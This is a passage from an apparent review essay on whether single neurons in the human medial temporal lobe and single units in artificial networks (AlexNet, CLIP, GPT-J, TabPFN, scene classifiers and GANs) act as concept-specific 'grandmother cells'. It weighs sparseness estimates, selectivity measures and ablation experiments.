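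The researchers showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, showing each one six times for one second. Later, usually on the same day, they showed between three and eight different pictures of each person or thing that had produced a response. They counted activity as a response if it exceeded the mean baseline by five standard deviations and included at least two spikes between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared. The patients only had to indicate whether they saw a human face.

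Of the 993 signals in the later sessions, 343 came from single neurons and 650 mixed the spikes of several neurons that the wires could not separate. Only 132 of the signals responded to any picture, and on average these responded to 2.8% of the pictures. Fifty-one of the 132 responded selectively to different pictures of the same person, landmark, animal or object, though eight of those 51 responded to two such subjects.

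The most famous cell was in the left hippocampus of one patient. It was almost silent before the pictures appeared, but fired about five spikes in response to each of the seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own. None of the other 80 pictures produced a significant response. The cell completely separated these seven photographs from the other 80, and no hidden unit in AlexNet completely separated any class from the rest. But separating seven photographs from 80 is far easier than separating a thousand from several hundred thousand. By the calculation used for silent units, 80 silent trials are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.7%. The cell also failed to respond to pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, so it responded to "nearly all instances" of her only when she was pictured alone.

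A cell in another patient's right hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, her written name, and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to pictures of Catwoman without her. In a third case, a signal from several neurons responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. The signal also responded to the words "Sydney Opera" but not "Eiffel Tower", which suggests that it was not just a visual response to the buildings' somewhat similar appearance.

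Eight of the 132 responsive signals reacted to both a person or object and its written name, and to no other name. Later recordings also tested spoken names. Roy cites a hippocampal neuron that fired to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Another neuron responded in the same way to Saddam Hussein and to nothing else in the test. These few cells meet the condition of invariance to form better than any unit in a purely visual network could.

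### How many things drive one cell

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that each cell responded to only one person or object. They pointed out that some cells responded to more than one, and that a short session covers only a tiny part of what a patient knows. They also reasoned that if each cell responded to one thing only, a hundred pictures would hardly ever include the right one, yet they had found pictures that made cells respond.

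Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), turned this third reason into an estimate. They defined a cell's sparseness, a, as the fraction of all the things a person can recognise that make the cell respond. For a strict grandmother neuron in someone who recognises U things, a = 1/U. In a session with N cells and S pictures, the expected number of responses is

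N × S × a

An average session had 42 cells and 88 pictures. An adult recognises perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object. If the number is 10,000, strict grandmother neurons would produce 42 × 88 / 10,000 = 0.37 responses per session, or about one in every three sessions. If it is 30,000, they would produce about one in every eight sessions. The recordings contained an average of 7.9 responsive cells per session, and many of those cells responded more than once.

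To estimate the sparseness a, Waydo and colleagues treated every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updated on the data with Bayes' rule. A cell that responded to none of 100 pictures would still have an expected sparseness of about 1%, because the calculation cannot distinguish a cell that responds to nothing from one that responds to one thing in 200. They therefore used the counts for whole sessions instead of single cells. The 34 sessions included 1,425 signals from 11 patients, and the mean estimate was 0.54%. If a person can recognise 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each cell would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. The two medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, so a typical picture would activate about five million.

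The estimate may be too high, because most neurons near an electrode stay silent throughout a session and are never counted, and because the patients saw unusually familiar things, which may produce more responses. It may also be too low, because some of the unresponsive cells that were counted may have nothing to do with recognising objects. Leaving out half of the unresponsive cells raised the estimate to 0.9%. For each cell to respond to only one thing, the estimate would have to be 50 to 150 times too high.

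The assumption that all cells share the same sparseness is a weaker point. At a sparseness of 0.54%, the model predicts 15.9 responsive cells in an average session, twice the actual number. The number of pictures that produced a response was about right (17.9 predicted, 16.4 found), so the responses were concentrated in fewer cells than the model predicts.

*Two-population model for MTL neurons* (Magyar and Collins, 2014) found the same mismatch in a later set of recordings and proposed two kinds of cell. In its best fit for the hippocampus, 6% of cells respond to 2.6% of stimuli, and the other 94% respond to only 0.1%. The table compares the 1,194 hippocampal signals with the two models' predictions for 97 pictures, calculated from the rounded fit values.

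| Pictures that drove the signal | Signals found | One sparseness (0.26%) | Two kinds of cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 927 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 235 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 or more | 15 | 0.2 | 18 |

A model in which all cells have the same sparseness predicts too many cells that respond to only one picture and almost none that respond to four or more. The model with two kinds of cell fits the data well in the hippocampus and in the entorhinal cortex, its main source of input, less well in the amygdala, and badly in the parahippocampal cortex.

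It also suggests that the famous cells probably belong to the very sparse majority, which would account for about 99 of the 113 signals that responded to exactly one picture. If a person can recognise 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each of these cells would respond to 10 to 30 of them, considerably fewer than Waydo's average but still more than one. The more active minority would respond to several hundred.

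Magyar and Collins think that even this understates the number, because people know tens of thousands of words and can remember thousands of pictures from a single day. They also add a term that the simple estimate leaves out. Seeing Aniston may activate other concepts, such as a television series or an evening spent watching it, and a cell for one of those would fire too. Sparseness is then

(concepts active at once × concepts per cell) / all stored concepts

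With a million stored concepts and a sparseness of 0.06%, the number of active concepts multiplied by the number of concepts per cell is 600. One concept could be active with each cell responding to 600 concepts, or 30 could be active with each cell responding to 20. If each cell responded to only one concept, as a strict grandmother neuron would, about 600 concepts would have to be active at once. The recordings do not exclude this, though it seems like a lot for one photograph.

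Some cells responded to more than one related concept, which fits the idea that related concepts become active together. The Aniston cell later responded to Lisa Kudrow, who starred with Aniston in the series *Friends*. A cell for Luke Skywalker also responded to Yoda, another Jedi from *Star Wars*, and Roy mentions one that responded to a spider and a snake but to no other animal. Each cell could still be described as responding to only one concept if that concept were widened to, for example, "actresses in *Friends*" or "Jedi", but the label would be chosen after seeing the responses. The Aniston cell might equally represent a memory in which both actresses appear.

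Quian Quiroga and his co-workers argued in a later paper, *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008), that these cells respond to few things but are not grandmother cells, and the figures support this. The cells are among the most selective ever recorded, and some are extraordinarily invariant, but the best estimates suggest that each responds to tens of things.

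### Regions and axes in a space of faces

Cells in the visual cortex of monkeys look far less selective. Rolls and Tovee (1995) concluded that face-responsive neurons there carry a distributed code for which face the monkey sees, and their measure put the average sparseness of a response at about 33%, some sixty times the human figure. Part of the gap comes from the measure. For a cell with firing rate r, it is the square of the mean rate divided by the mean of the squared rates:

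⟨r⟩² / ⟨r²⟩

For a cell that is either silent or fires at one fixed rate, this measure equals the fraction of stimuli it responds to. Magyar and Collins show that in other cells, weak background activity can dominate it. Suppose a cell fires no spikes for 500 of 1,000 pictures, two spikes for 499, and 20 spikes for the remaining one. The measure is about 0.43, although only one picture produced a strong response. The two percentages are therefore not directly comparable, though the monkey cells may still be much less selective than the human ones.

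A more useful question is what such a cell responds *to*. One can describe a face by a list of numbers, for example for the width of the jaw or the darkness of the skin, and treat the list as a point x in a space of features. This is a space of stimuli and differs from a layer's activation space, whose axes are units. Two simple kinds of cell are then possible:

axis cell: r = w · x + b

region cell: r = exp(−|x − c|² / 2σ²)

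The axis cell measures how far a face lies along one direction, w, like an artificial unit before its activation function. The region cell responds to faces near a preferred point, c, and σ sets how wide the region is. If faces have two features and w points along the first, an axis cell responds equally to (2, −3), (2, 0) and (2, 5), however different they look. A narrow region cell centred on (2, 0) responds only to the second of these faces.

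In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017), Chang and Tsao found axis cells in the face areas of macaque monkeys. They described each face by 50 numbers for shape and appearance, and a cell's firing rose roughly in proportion to the face's position along one direction in that space. The cell responded nearly the same way to faces that differed only at right angles to this direction. From the activity of about 200 cells, the researchers could reconstruct the face the monkey had seen. No single axis cell identifies a person, but one could look like a grandmother neuron if the test set contained only one face far out along its axis.

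In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe* (2020), Cao, Wang and colleagues reported neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus that were closer to region cells. They showed patients photographs of celebrities and placed the same photographs in the feature space of a deep network trained to recognise faces. Some neurons responded to several people who lay close together in that space. A neuron's region also predicted its response to new faces, including unfamiliar ones, so shared fame or a shared television series cannot fully explain the responses.

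This experiment is the most direct biological link between single-cell selectivity and clustering. If all the photographs of one person lie close together, a cell that responds to a narrow region can respond to that person only, while a cell with a wider region responds to several people who look alike. If each person's photographs were scattered, the cell would respond to an assortment of photographs of many people. Clustering therefore helps to explain why a cell responds to whole identities. It doesn't explain why the cell responds to a region in the first place, or why the region is so small, and an axis cell with access to the same clusters could respond to many of them. The clusters were also found in an artificial network's description of the photographs, which does not establish that the patients' neural activity formed clusters too.

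A region that represents visual features also cannot account for a cell that responds to a written name. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) contrast the graded responses of visual cortex with the selective responses of the medial temporal lobe, and argue that medial temporal lobe neurons tend not to represent sensory features. They propose that a full memory combines mostly invariant cells for identity with sensory detail in the neocortex. The two accounts may describe different cells. Cells that responded to both a picture and a name made up only 6% of the responsive signals in the 2005 study, so many others could depend on how a face looks.

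### Selectivity without meaning

The neuroscientist Gabriel Kreiman, a co-author of the 2005 study, has since warned against reading too much into a neuron's preference for one category. *What do neurons really want* (Kreiman, 2019) supports this warning with a small artificial network with six output units, trained to sort photographs into biological cells, Labradors, fire ants, sports cars, roses and ice. Kreiman then showed the network human faces and houses, two categories it had not been trained on. A simple classifier given only the six outputs told faces from houses with 86% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

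The sports car unit separated faces from houses best, even though the Labrador unit's training pictures included animal faces. An experimenter who had tested the sports car unit only on faces and houses might well have called it a face unit, although its mean response to sports cars was about ten times its mean response to faces. Kreiman repeated the test with a network trained only on desks and fried rice, and its two outputs still separated faces from houses with 73% accuracy.

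Kreiman therefore proposes using purely visual networks as the null hypothesis, so that a neuron's response counts as evidence of abstract meaning only if such a network cannot reproduce it. For example, a neuron that encodes meaning would respond similarly to a tennis ball and a tennis racket, but differently to a lemon that looks like the ball. Kreiman knew of no neuron that generalised across a ball, a racket, a court and the word "Wimbledon". Neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that learned to sort blended images of cats and dogs are a partial example. Their responses depended more on category than on visual similarity, and changed when the monkeys learned a new category boundary.

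The argument is weaker for the human cells. Kreiman grants that visual similarity can't easily explain responses to written names or to things that patients imagined. But he doubts that the cells serve visual recognition. Their responses begin 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, well after selective responses in visual cortex, and people can categorise images sooner than that. Quian Quiroga and colleagues also note that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. If the brain uses these cells to represent the concept of Jennifer Aniston, it probably does so for memory.

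No one has removed all the cells for one concept from a human brain, so the evidence on how the brain uses them is indirect. The nearest thing to an ablation is in *Encoding of categories by noncategory-specific neurons in the inferior temporal cortex* (Thomas, Van Hulle and Vogels, 2001), which analyzed recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys that had learned to distinguish pictures of trees from other pictures. Some cells responded only to members of one category, and many responded to members of both. The researchers trained an artificial network to sort the pictures using the cells' spike counts, and it did just as well when they left out the category-specific cells.

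This counts against the idea that category-specific cells are *necessary* for categorisation, since the remaining cells carried enough information. It is weaker evidence that the monkeys did not use them, because the researchers removed the cells only from a data set, not from the monkeys' brains. In Kreiman's network, a classifier can find faces in the outputs of units for cars and roses, so a classifier would probably also find trees in the responses of broadly responsive cells, whether or not the brain reads them that way. "Tree" may also be the wrong concept to test, since a cell that fires to only some trees could be a good detector of palms. Redundancy would produce the same result too, as it would in a real ablation that spared some copies.

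### Context, word meaning and verbal descriptions

Recent recordings have tested responses to more than isolated pictures, and the results do not all support one kind of code. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe* (2025) describes patients who learned two stories about the same person or place. Nearly all the neurons that responded to the person or place did so equally in both stories. Researchers could tell from the activity who a story was about, but not which story it was. This is further evidence of invariance and makes it less likely that each of these cells represents one particular episode.

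Franch and colleagues, by contrast, found a distributed code for the meaning of spoken words. For *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus* (2025), they recorded hundreds of neurons while patients listened to stories. Individual neurons responded to words from several unrelated categories of meaning, much like polysemantic units, and the researchers could decode a word's meaning in context from many neurons together. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* also reports a distributed code, for five categories of picture that people held in memory. Its decoding model, fitted to 721 neurons from 24 people, used a broad share of the neurons, though each contributed only at certain moments.

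These results need not conflict with the Aniston cell. They involve common words and broad categories, whereas the Aniston cell responded to a familiar individual. The methods also differ, since a decoding model uses any useful information in a neuron's firing, while the 2005 study counted only responses far above baseline. A neuron can help a little in decoding many categories and still fire strongly to very few things.

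Language can also be used to describe neurons. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate one, in macaque monkeys. They ran 1.2 million photographs through a "digital twin", an artificial network that predicts each neuron's response to any image. For each neuron, a language model used captions of the 15 photographs with the strongest predicted responses and the 15 with the weakest to write a short description of each set. An image generator then made new pictures from the descriptions, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

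For 96.1% of the V4 neurons, pictures made from the description produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural images, compared with about 10% for random photographs. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked for 97.6% of V4 neurons but only 56% of those in V1, perhaps because words capture fine visual detail poorly.

The new pictures make this a better test than the top images alone, but it still doesn't test exclusivity. Five per cent of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000, and all of them reach the neuron's threshold, whether or not they fit the description. The predictions also come from the twin, not the monkeys. The descriptions in V4 combine form, colour and texture, and few people would call such a combination a concept, so these are grandmother neurons in the weak sense at most.

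## Concept-selective units in artificial networks

Researchers can switch off any unit in an artificial network and run the same inputs again, which no surgeon could do with a neuron in a patient. Since 2014 they have described units for lamps, favourable reviews, Donald Trump and Python code. Nearly all of these reports show that a unit responds strongly to a concept, but far fewer test whether it responds to anything else or whether the network depends on the unit.

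### Object detectors in scene classifiers

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) reported the first well-known concept-selective units in an artificial network. The network had AlexNet's architecture and had learned from 2.4 million photographs to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. Its training labels gave only the kind of scene and did not identify objects such as beds or paintings.

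To see what the network relied on, the researchers removed pieces of a photograph one at a time, always choosing the piece that mattered least to the correct answer, until the network got the scene wrong. In bedroom photographs with hand-labelled objects, the bed still remained at the end in 87% of cases, compared with 28% for a wall and 21% for a window. The network evidently used beds to recognise bedrooms, but this doesn't show that any single unit represented them.

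Zhou and colleagues tested the precision of units in a scene-trained network by asking online workers to judge each unit's top 60 images. About 60% of the units in each layer passed the 75% precision threshold for some theme, such as a colour, a texture or an object. In the last convolutional stage, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. A network with the same architecture had fewer object units when trained on ImageNet, even though ImageNet's labels name objects. One plausible reason is that hidden layers learn the parts of whatever the labels name, and the parts of a scene are objects.

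Many objects had several units: 15 for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps. Each lamp unit preferred a particular type of lamp, so they were not redundant copies. Such a unit fails the first condition for "lamp" but might meet it for a narrower concept. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared in a large set of labelled scenes, and at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative object. An object's usefulness for the task therefore seems to matter more than how often it appears.

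All this rests on 60 images per unit, and Gale and colleagues' tests of supposed bus detectors showed how little that can guarantee. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used a measure that takes more of a unit's activity into account. They examined VGG-16, this time trained on 365 kinds of scene, and counted a unit as active wherever its output was in the top 1% of its values over all images and positions. A second network marked where each of 1,825 concepts appeared. The score for a unit and a concept is the overlap between the two regions:

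IoU = area where the unit is active and the concept is present / area where either is true

With a cut-off of 4% for intersection over union (IoU), the 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and eight colours.

Unit 150 matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 9%. The definition limits this score because it makes every unit active in exactly 1% of positions. If a concept fills only 0.1% of them, even a perfect detector can't exceed 10%. In a second test, which is easier to interpret, Bau and colleagues set a threshold on unit 150 and used it to tell ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from all its other classes. The network had not seen any of these classes in training. The balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of aeroplane images correctly identified and the share of other images correctly rejected, was 85.6%.

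This corresponds to an informedness of 2 × 0.856 − 1 = 0.71, better than most hidden units and somewhat below AlexNet's Monarch unit. If the errors are evenly divided, the unit detects 85.6% of aeroplanes and responds to 14.4% of everything else. But with two aeroplane classes among 1,000 classes of equal size, aeroplanes are so rare that they would make up only about 1.2% of the images above the threshold. Unit 150 is good evidence that a network can learn about objects from scene labels, but it isn't exclusive to aeroplanes at that threshold.

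### A unit for sentiment

Three years after the first object detectors were found, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI found a unit that tracks sentiment. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), they trained a recurrent network, which reads text piece by piece and updates its hidden units as it goes, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. They trained it only to predict the next byte, which in English is usually the next character, and gave it no labels showing which reviews were favourable.

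The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to the network's 4,096 hidden units, with a penalty that pushed most of the classifier's weights to zero. One of the units that still contributed stood out. A threshold on this unit alone separated positive from negative film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. The distribution of the unit's values had two distinct peaks, one for each kind of review, so the reviews were clustered along this one axis.

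Radford and colleagues inferred that the unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. The two percentages show only that the other 4,095 units add little when combined with the sentiment unit. Those units might do almost as well without it, and testing this would require a classifier that had no access to the unit.

Exclusivity is difficult even to define here, because the researchers passed the unit's value through tanh, which has no clear "off" state. The test included only positive and negative film reviews, so it did not measure how the unit responds to other kinds of text, such as recipes or train timetables. A unit that also tracked, for example, the politeness of business letters could have achieved the same score.

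The evidence for the fourth condition is stronger. When the researchers held the unit at 1 during text generation, the network produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!". When they held it at −1, the network produced complaints about missing barcodes and wasted money, although some of these reviews contained a cheerful sentence. These results show that later computations respond to the unit, which influences what the network writes. Unlike ablation, however, holding the unit at a fixed value does not test whether the network could still express sentiment without it.

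### People and places in CLIP

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) made the comparison with the Jennifer Aniston cell explicit. It examined CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match images with their captions. CLIP has separate parts for processing images and text. The paper studied the last convolutional layer of the image part, where a unit can respond to a word only if the word is visible in the picture.

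One unit in CLIP responded to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, to drawings of him, to spiders and to the written word "spider". By comparison, a person-detecting unit in an older image classifier responded to photographed faces, but not significantly to drawn faces or to text. Other CLIP units responded to emotions, holidays, brands, artistic styles or regions of the world. There was no unit for Aniston herself, but a unit for the television series *Friends* responded to her.

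*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* classifies 38 of 50 sampled units (76%) as interpretable, nine as polysemantic and three as uninterpretable, based on synthesised images, the photographs that activated each unit most, and pictures of English words. The same kind of evidence made AlexNet's butterfly unit appear to detect only butterflies, so the 76% is best read as the share of units whose strongest activations are interpretable.

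"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" examines a few units across their full range of activation, including the unit for Donald Trump, the only person with a unit in every version of CLIP studied. The researchers labelled about 650 images that activated this unit to different degrees. Among images that produced activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump. The unit responded to photographs, effigies, caricatures and slogans, and more weakly to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. The article interprets such a unit as representing many things associated with a person, with the person activating it most strongly.

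Goh and colleagues think these associations distinguish the units from grandmother neurons, at least as many neuroscientists use the term. Bowers's threshold criterion is less strict, and the Trump unit comes close to meeting it. But Goh and colleagues do not report the share of Trump pictures that activate the unit above 30 standard deviations. A threshold high enough to exclude pictures of Pence may also exclude many pictures of Trump.

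A unit can respond to different things at different levels of activity. The researchers labelled more than 400 images for a unit associated with East Africa. Its strongest responses were to flags, country names and other national symbols, while its medium responses, which were much more common, were mostly to people of African descent. The top images alone therefore show only a small part of the unit's behaviour.

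CLIP can also recognise many things for which it has no dedicated unit. It represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of units, and the Trump unit helps to represent Pence. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the study, adds that CLIP could often identify a photograph as San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but the researchers found no San Francisco unit. The city did not seem to be represented by a combination of "California" and "city" units either. The polysemantic units included one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which may be linked by their similar spelling, and one for actors and velociraptors, whose link is unclear.

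The evidence that CLIP uses these units is mostly indirect. A classifier fitted using an average of only three units per ImageNet class had the right class among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time. That is high for so few units, but researchers added the classifier to CLIP, so the result shows that the information is available, not that CLIP uses it. Adding text to images is a more direct test. OpenAI reports that one finance unit responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and that writing dollar signs over a picture of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. The dollar signs presumably change many other units too, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the finance unit.

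The invariance to form is less surprising given that CLIP has to map pictures to meanings to match them to captions, as Feucht and Bau (2024) point out in *Neuron Interpretation*, their notes for a university course. Feucht is surprised that some of these meanings each end up in a single unit, but finds it odd to treat the units as analogous to the human cells, whose interpretation is disputed.

### Units in language models

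A unit in GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, shows that a network can link words to pictures without CLIP's kind of training. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-J captioned photographs. A trained layer called an adapter converted the output of a separate image encoder into input for GPT-J. The researchers then used gradients to estimate how much each unit contributed to the model's score for a given word in the caption. Unit 2019 in layer 14 detected horses, and heatmaps showed where in the picture such units were active.

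This method starts from the model's output, so it bears on the fourth condition in a way that a list of top images doesn't. But a gradient measures how the output would respond to a very small change in the unit, and switching the unit off is a large change that can have a different effect.

Most searches of language models start from a concept instead. Feucht and Bau describe a search by Wes Gurnee and co-authors that used sparse probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property of the text, such as whether it is in German. A sparse probe can use only *k* of the units in a layer, rather than all of them as an ordinary probe can. With *k* = 1, researchers look for the single unit that best separates German text from the rest.

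The search found single units in middle layers that responded to broad properties of the context, including one for Python code. In early layers it found polysemantic units, each responding to many unrelated, rare phrases. Concept units therefore seem to be more common in the middle of a network, as they were in the image generators that Bau and colleagues studied. In their scene classifier, however, the units for whole objects were concentrated at the end.

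Larger models have more units available for rarer concepts, so more of their units might match a given list of concepts. But their units may also divide concepts more finely, which can lower the score for a fixed concept. Where a small model has one unit for text in capitals, a large one could have separate units for acronyms, constants in Python programs and emphasis in online posts. Each of these would miss most capitalised text, so it would score lower than the small model's unit on a probe for "capitals", even if it responded almost exclusively to its own narrower concept.

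A successful probe also leaves the question of use open, since it shows only that one can read a property from a unit.

### The 2026 search in a tabular model

In January 2026, *In Search of Grandmother Cells* reported a search of TabPFN, a pretrained network that makes predictions from tables rather than images or text. The researchers gave it emergency department records and had it predict death in hospital, transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, a critical outcome, and admission to hospital. TabPFN did as well as the best earlier machine-learning methods. For concepts, the researchers used diagnostic codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) at three levels of detail.

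The search covered every pairing of a code with one of the 192 outputs of each of the model's 12 layers, which makes 12 × 192 = 2,304 units. The researchers ranked the units by their mutual information with each code and converted the rank into a *surprisal*:

surprisal = −ln(fraction of units that carry at least as much information about the code)

The top-ranked unit for a code has a surprisal of ln 2,304 = 7.74, and a unit in the middle of the ranking has a surprisal of 0.69. Selectivity is again a ratio, the code's share of the unit's total surprisal. The researchers chose one pairing for each outcome from those with the best combinations of the two scores. The ranks in the table follow from the surprisals.

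| Predicted outcome | Layer and unit | Code | Surprisal | Rank among 2,304 units | Selectivity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 12, unit 113 | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission to hospital | 8, unit 49 | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 7 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | 9, unit 78 | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
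| Critical outcome | 1, unit 62 | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The best case, unit 113, is fairly specific by this measure. Its surprisals for all other codes add up to only 2.27, which is what a unit would get for ranking in the top tenth for a single other code. However, four other units carried at least as much information about congenital malformations. No unit carried more information about transport accidents than unit 62, but unit 62 also ranked high for other codes.

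Unit 62 ranked first out of 2,304 but has a p-value of 1.00 because of the correction for the number of tests. The probability of ranking first by chance is 1/2,304, and the correction multiplies this by twice the number of units and by the number of codes. The product is always above 1, so a high rank can never be significant by itself. The paper acknowledges that selectivity effectively decides which units pass, and that the test treats units and codes as independent even though units in the same layer are related, as are diagnoses.

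The researchers conclude that some units are moderately selective but that none is a grandmother cell, because no unit's selectivity exceeded 0.73. Even a score close to 1 would have left most of the conditions for a grandmother cell untested. Mutual information doesn't show whether a unit is active for nearly all patients with a code or only a small fraction of them, and a unit that becomes inactive for a diagnosis can score as high as one that responds to it. The researchers suggest that unit 49 is linked to chest injuries from traffic accidents, because its activity was related to low blood oxygen and to the urgency of the case. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the study included no intervention that could test it.

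The study does search for selective units without hand-picking examples. The paper plots all the units, most of which were neither salient nor selective for any code. The fame of individual units, such as the sentiment unit and the Spider-Man unit, makes it easy to forget how many others nobody wrote about.

### Switching units off

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) made the most direct challenge to selective units in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, by switching units off regardless of what they seemed to represent. They used a small network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. For each unit, they calculated the mean-activity score, then held the unit at zero and measured how much worse the network did on test images.

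Selective units were no more important to these networks than unselective ones, judging by the damage done by removing them. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and that damage was 0.095 for the digits, close to none. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

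Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that relied more on single units generalised worse. They trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. As the researchers removed units, these networks deteriorated much faster than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with its true labels, the five that generalised best also withstood the removal of units better than the five that generalised worst. But the memorising networks were also more sensitive to random noise added to all units at once, so their fragility was not specific to the axes of single units.

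In reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit hardly affects accuracy averaged over all classes. But it found that the damage to particular classes could be considerable, and that a unit's selectivity predicted this damage reasonably well. However, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, reports a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude between a unit's selectivity and the largest loss for any class. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

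Bau and colleagues removed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their scene classifier, one at a time, and ranked the units by how much accuracy each class lost. For "ski resort", the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers measured how well the network distinguished ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, and how accurately it classified scenes across all 365 classes, where guessing gives 0.27%.

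| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Fewer than 1% of the layer's units thus accounted for more than half of the network's advantage over guessing. Results were similar for other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for each class lowered average accuracy to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by just 3.6 points. The researchers ranked the units on the training images and measured accuracy on separate ones, so the ranking was not fitted to chance features of the test set.

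These experiments satisfy the fourth condition better than any other evidence so far, but only for groups of units and for scenes. They don't show that the network relies on the snow unit alone to detect snow. The units that best matched a human concept were important to many classes, while units important to one class or none were harder to interpret. A snow unit presumably helps the network recognize glaciers and ski slopes as well as ski resorts. In Plaut and McClelland's terms, the layer comes close to a local code for some objects and is a distributed code for scenes.

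### Removing trees and adding doors

Switching off units is a more vivid test in image generators, because an observer can see what disappears from the picture. Bau and colleagues studied a generative adversarial network, which learns to turn lists of random numbers into realistic images. A tree unit in such a network helps produce trees rather than detect them, since it is active before there is any picture.

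In a network that generates outdoor church scenes, removing 20 tree units eliminated more than half of the tree pixels. The other objects stayed in place, and the network filled the gaps with the parts of the building that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 door units added doors whose size and style suited the building, but only where a door was plausible, such as in place of a window, and not in the sky or on a tree. The door units therefore influence the picture but do not determine it alone, because later layers combine their activity with the context.

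Some objects were harder to remove. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), removing 20 of 512 units at a time from a generator of conference rooms made tables and chairs smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated them. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to generate chairs as a required part of a conference room. The chairs may instead have depended on more than 20 units, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

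### Why ablation studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from averaging accuracy over many classes. In a test with 365 equally common classes, a network that can no longer recognise one class loses at most 0.27 percentage points of average accuracy. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 ski resort units, average accuracy fell by 0.7 points, so accuracy on some other classes must have fallen too. But anyone who looked only at the average would have called the units unimportant.

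This can't explain everything that Morcos and colleagues found. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes each, so losing one class would have a large effect on the average. The choice of selectivity measure may also help explain their results. A unit that responds to a single image gets the maximum mean-activity score, but removing it changes almost nothing. If many of the "highly selective" units were like this, they would weaken the correlation even if true class detectors were important. Morcos and colleagues obtained similar results with mutual information, but that measure favours units with information about several classes, so it doesn't specifically identify class detectors either.

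Redundancy also hides the importance of units. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites an experiment by Amjad and colleagues, who found, like Morcos, that selective units seemed unimportant when removed one at a time. When they removed many units together, selectivity appeared mildly beneficial. Testing only for class selectivity can also hide the importance of units that are selective for other features. Ukita found that removing units highly selective for edge orientation reduced the accuracy of convolutional networks more than removing less selective ones.

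The effect of switching off a unit also depends on the value that replaces its activity. Morcos and colleagues found that holding a unit at its average activity did more damage than holding it at zero. A selective ReLU unit is already at zero for most inputs, whereas holding it at its average gives the network a weak signal of the unit's concept for every image. Experiments that use different replacement values are therefore not quite comparable.

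When a network is retrained, the remaining units can compensate for deleted ones. Bau and colleagues note that engineers who compress networks can delete many units and recover the overall accuracy this way. An ablation without retraining therefore shows only what the present network uses. Retraining after the ablation shows what a network of that kind can do without, which may include units that were essential before retraining.

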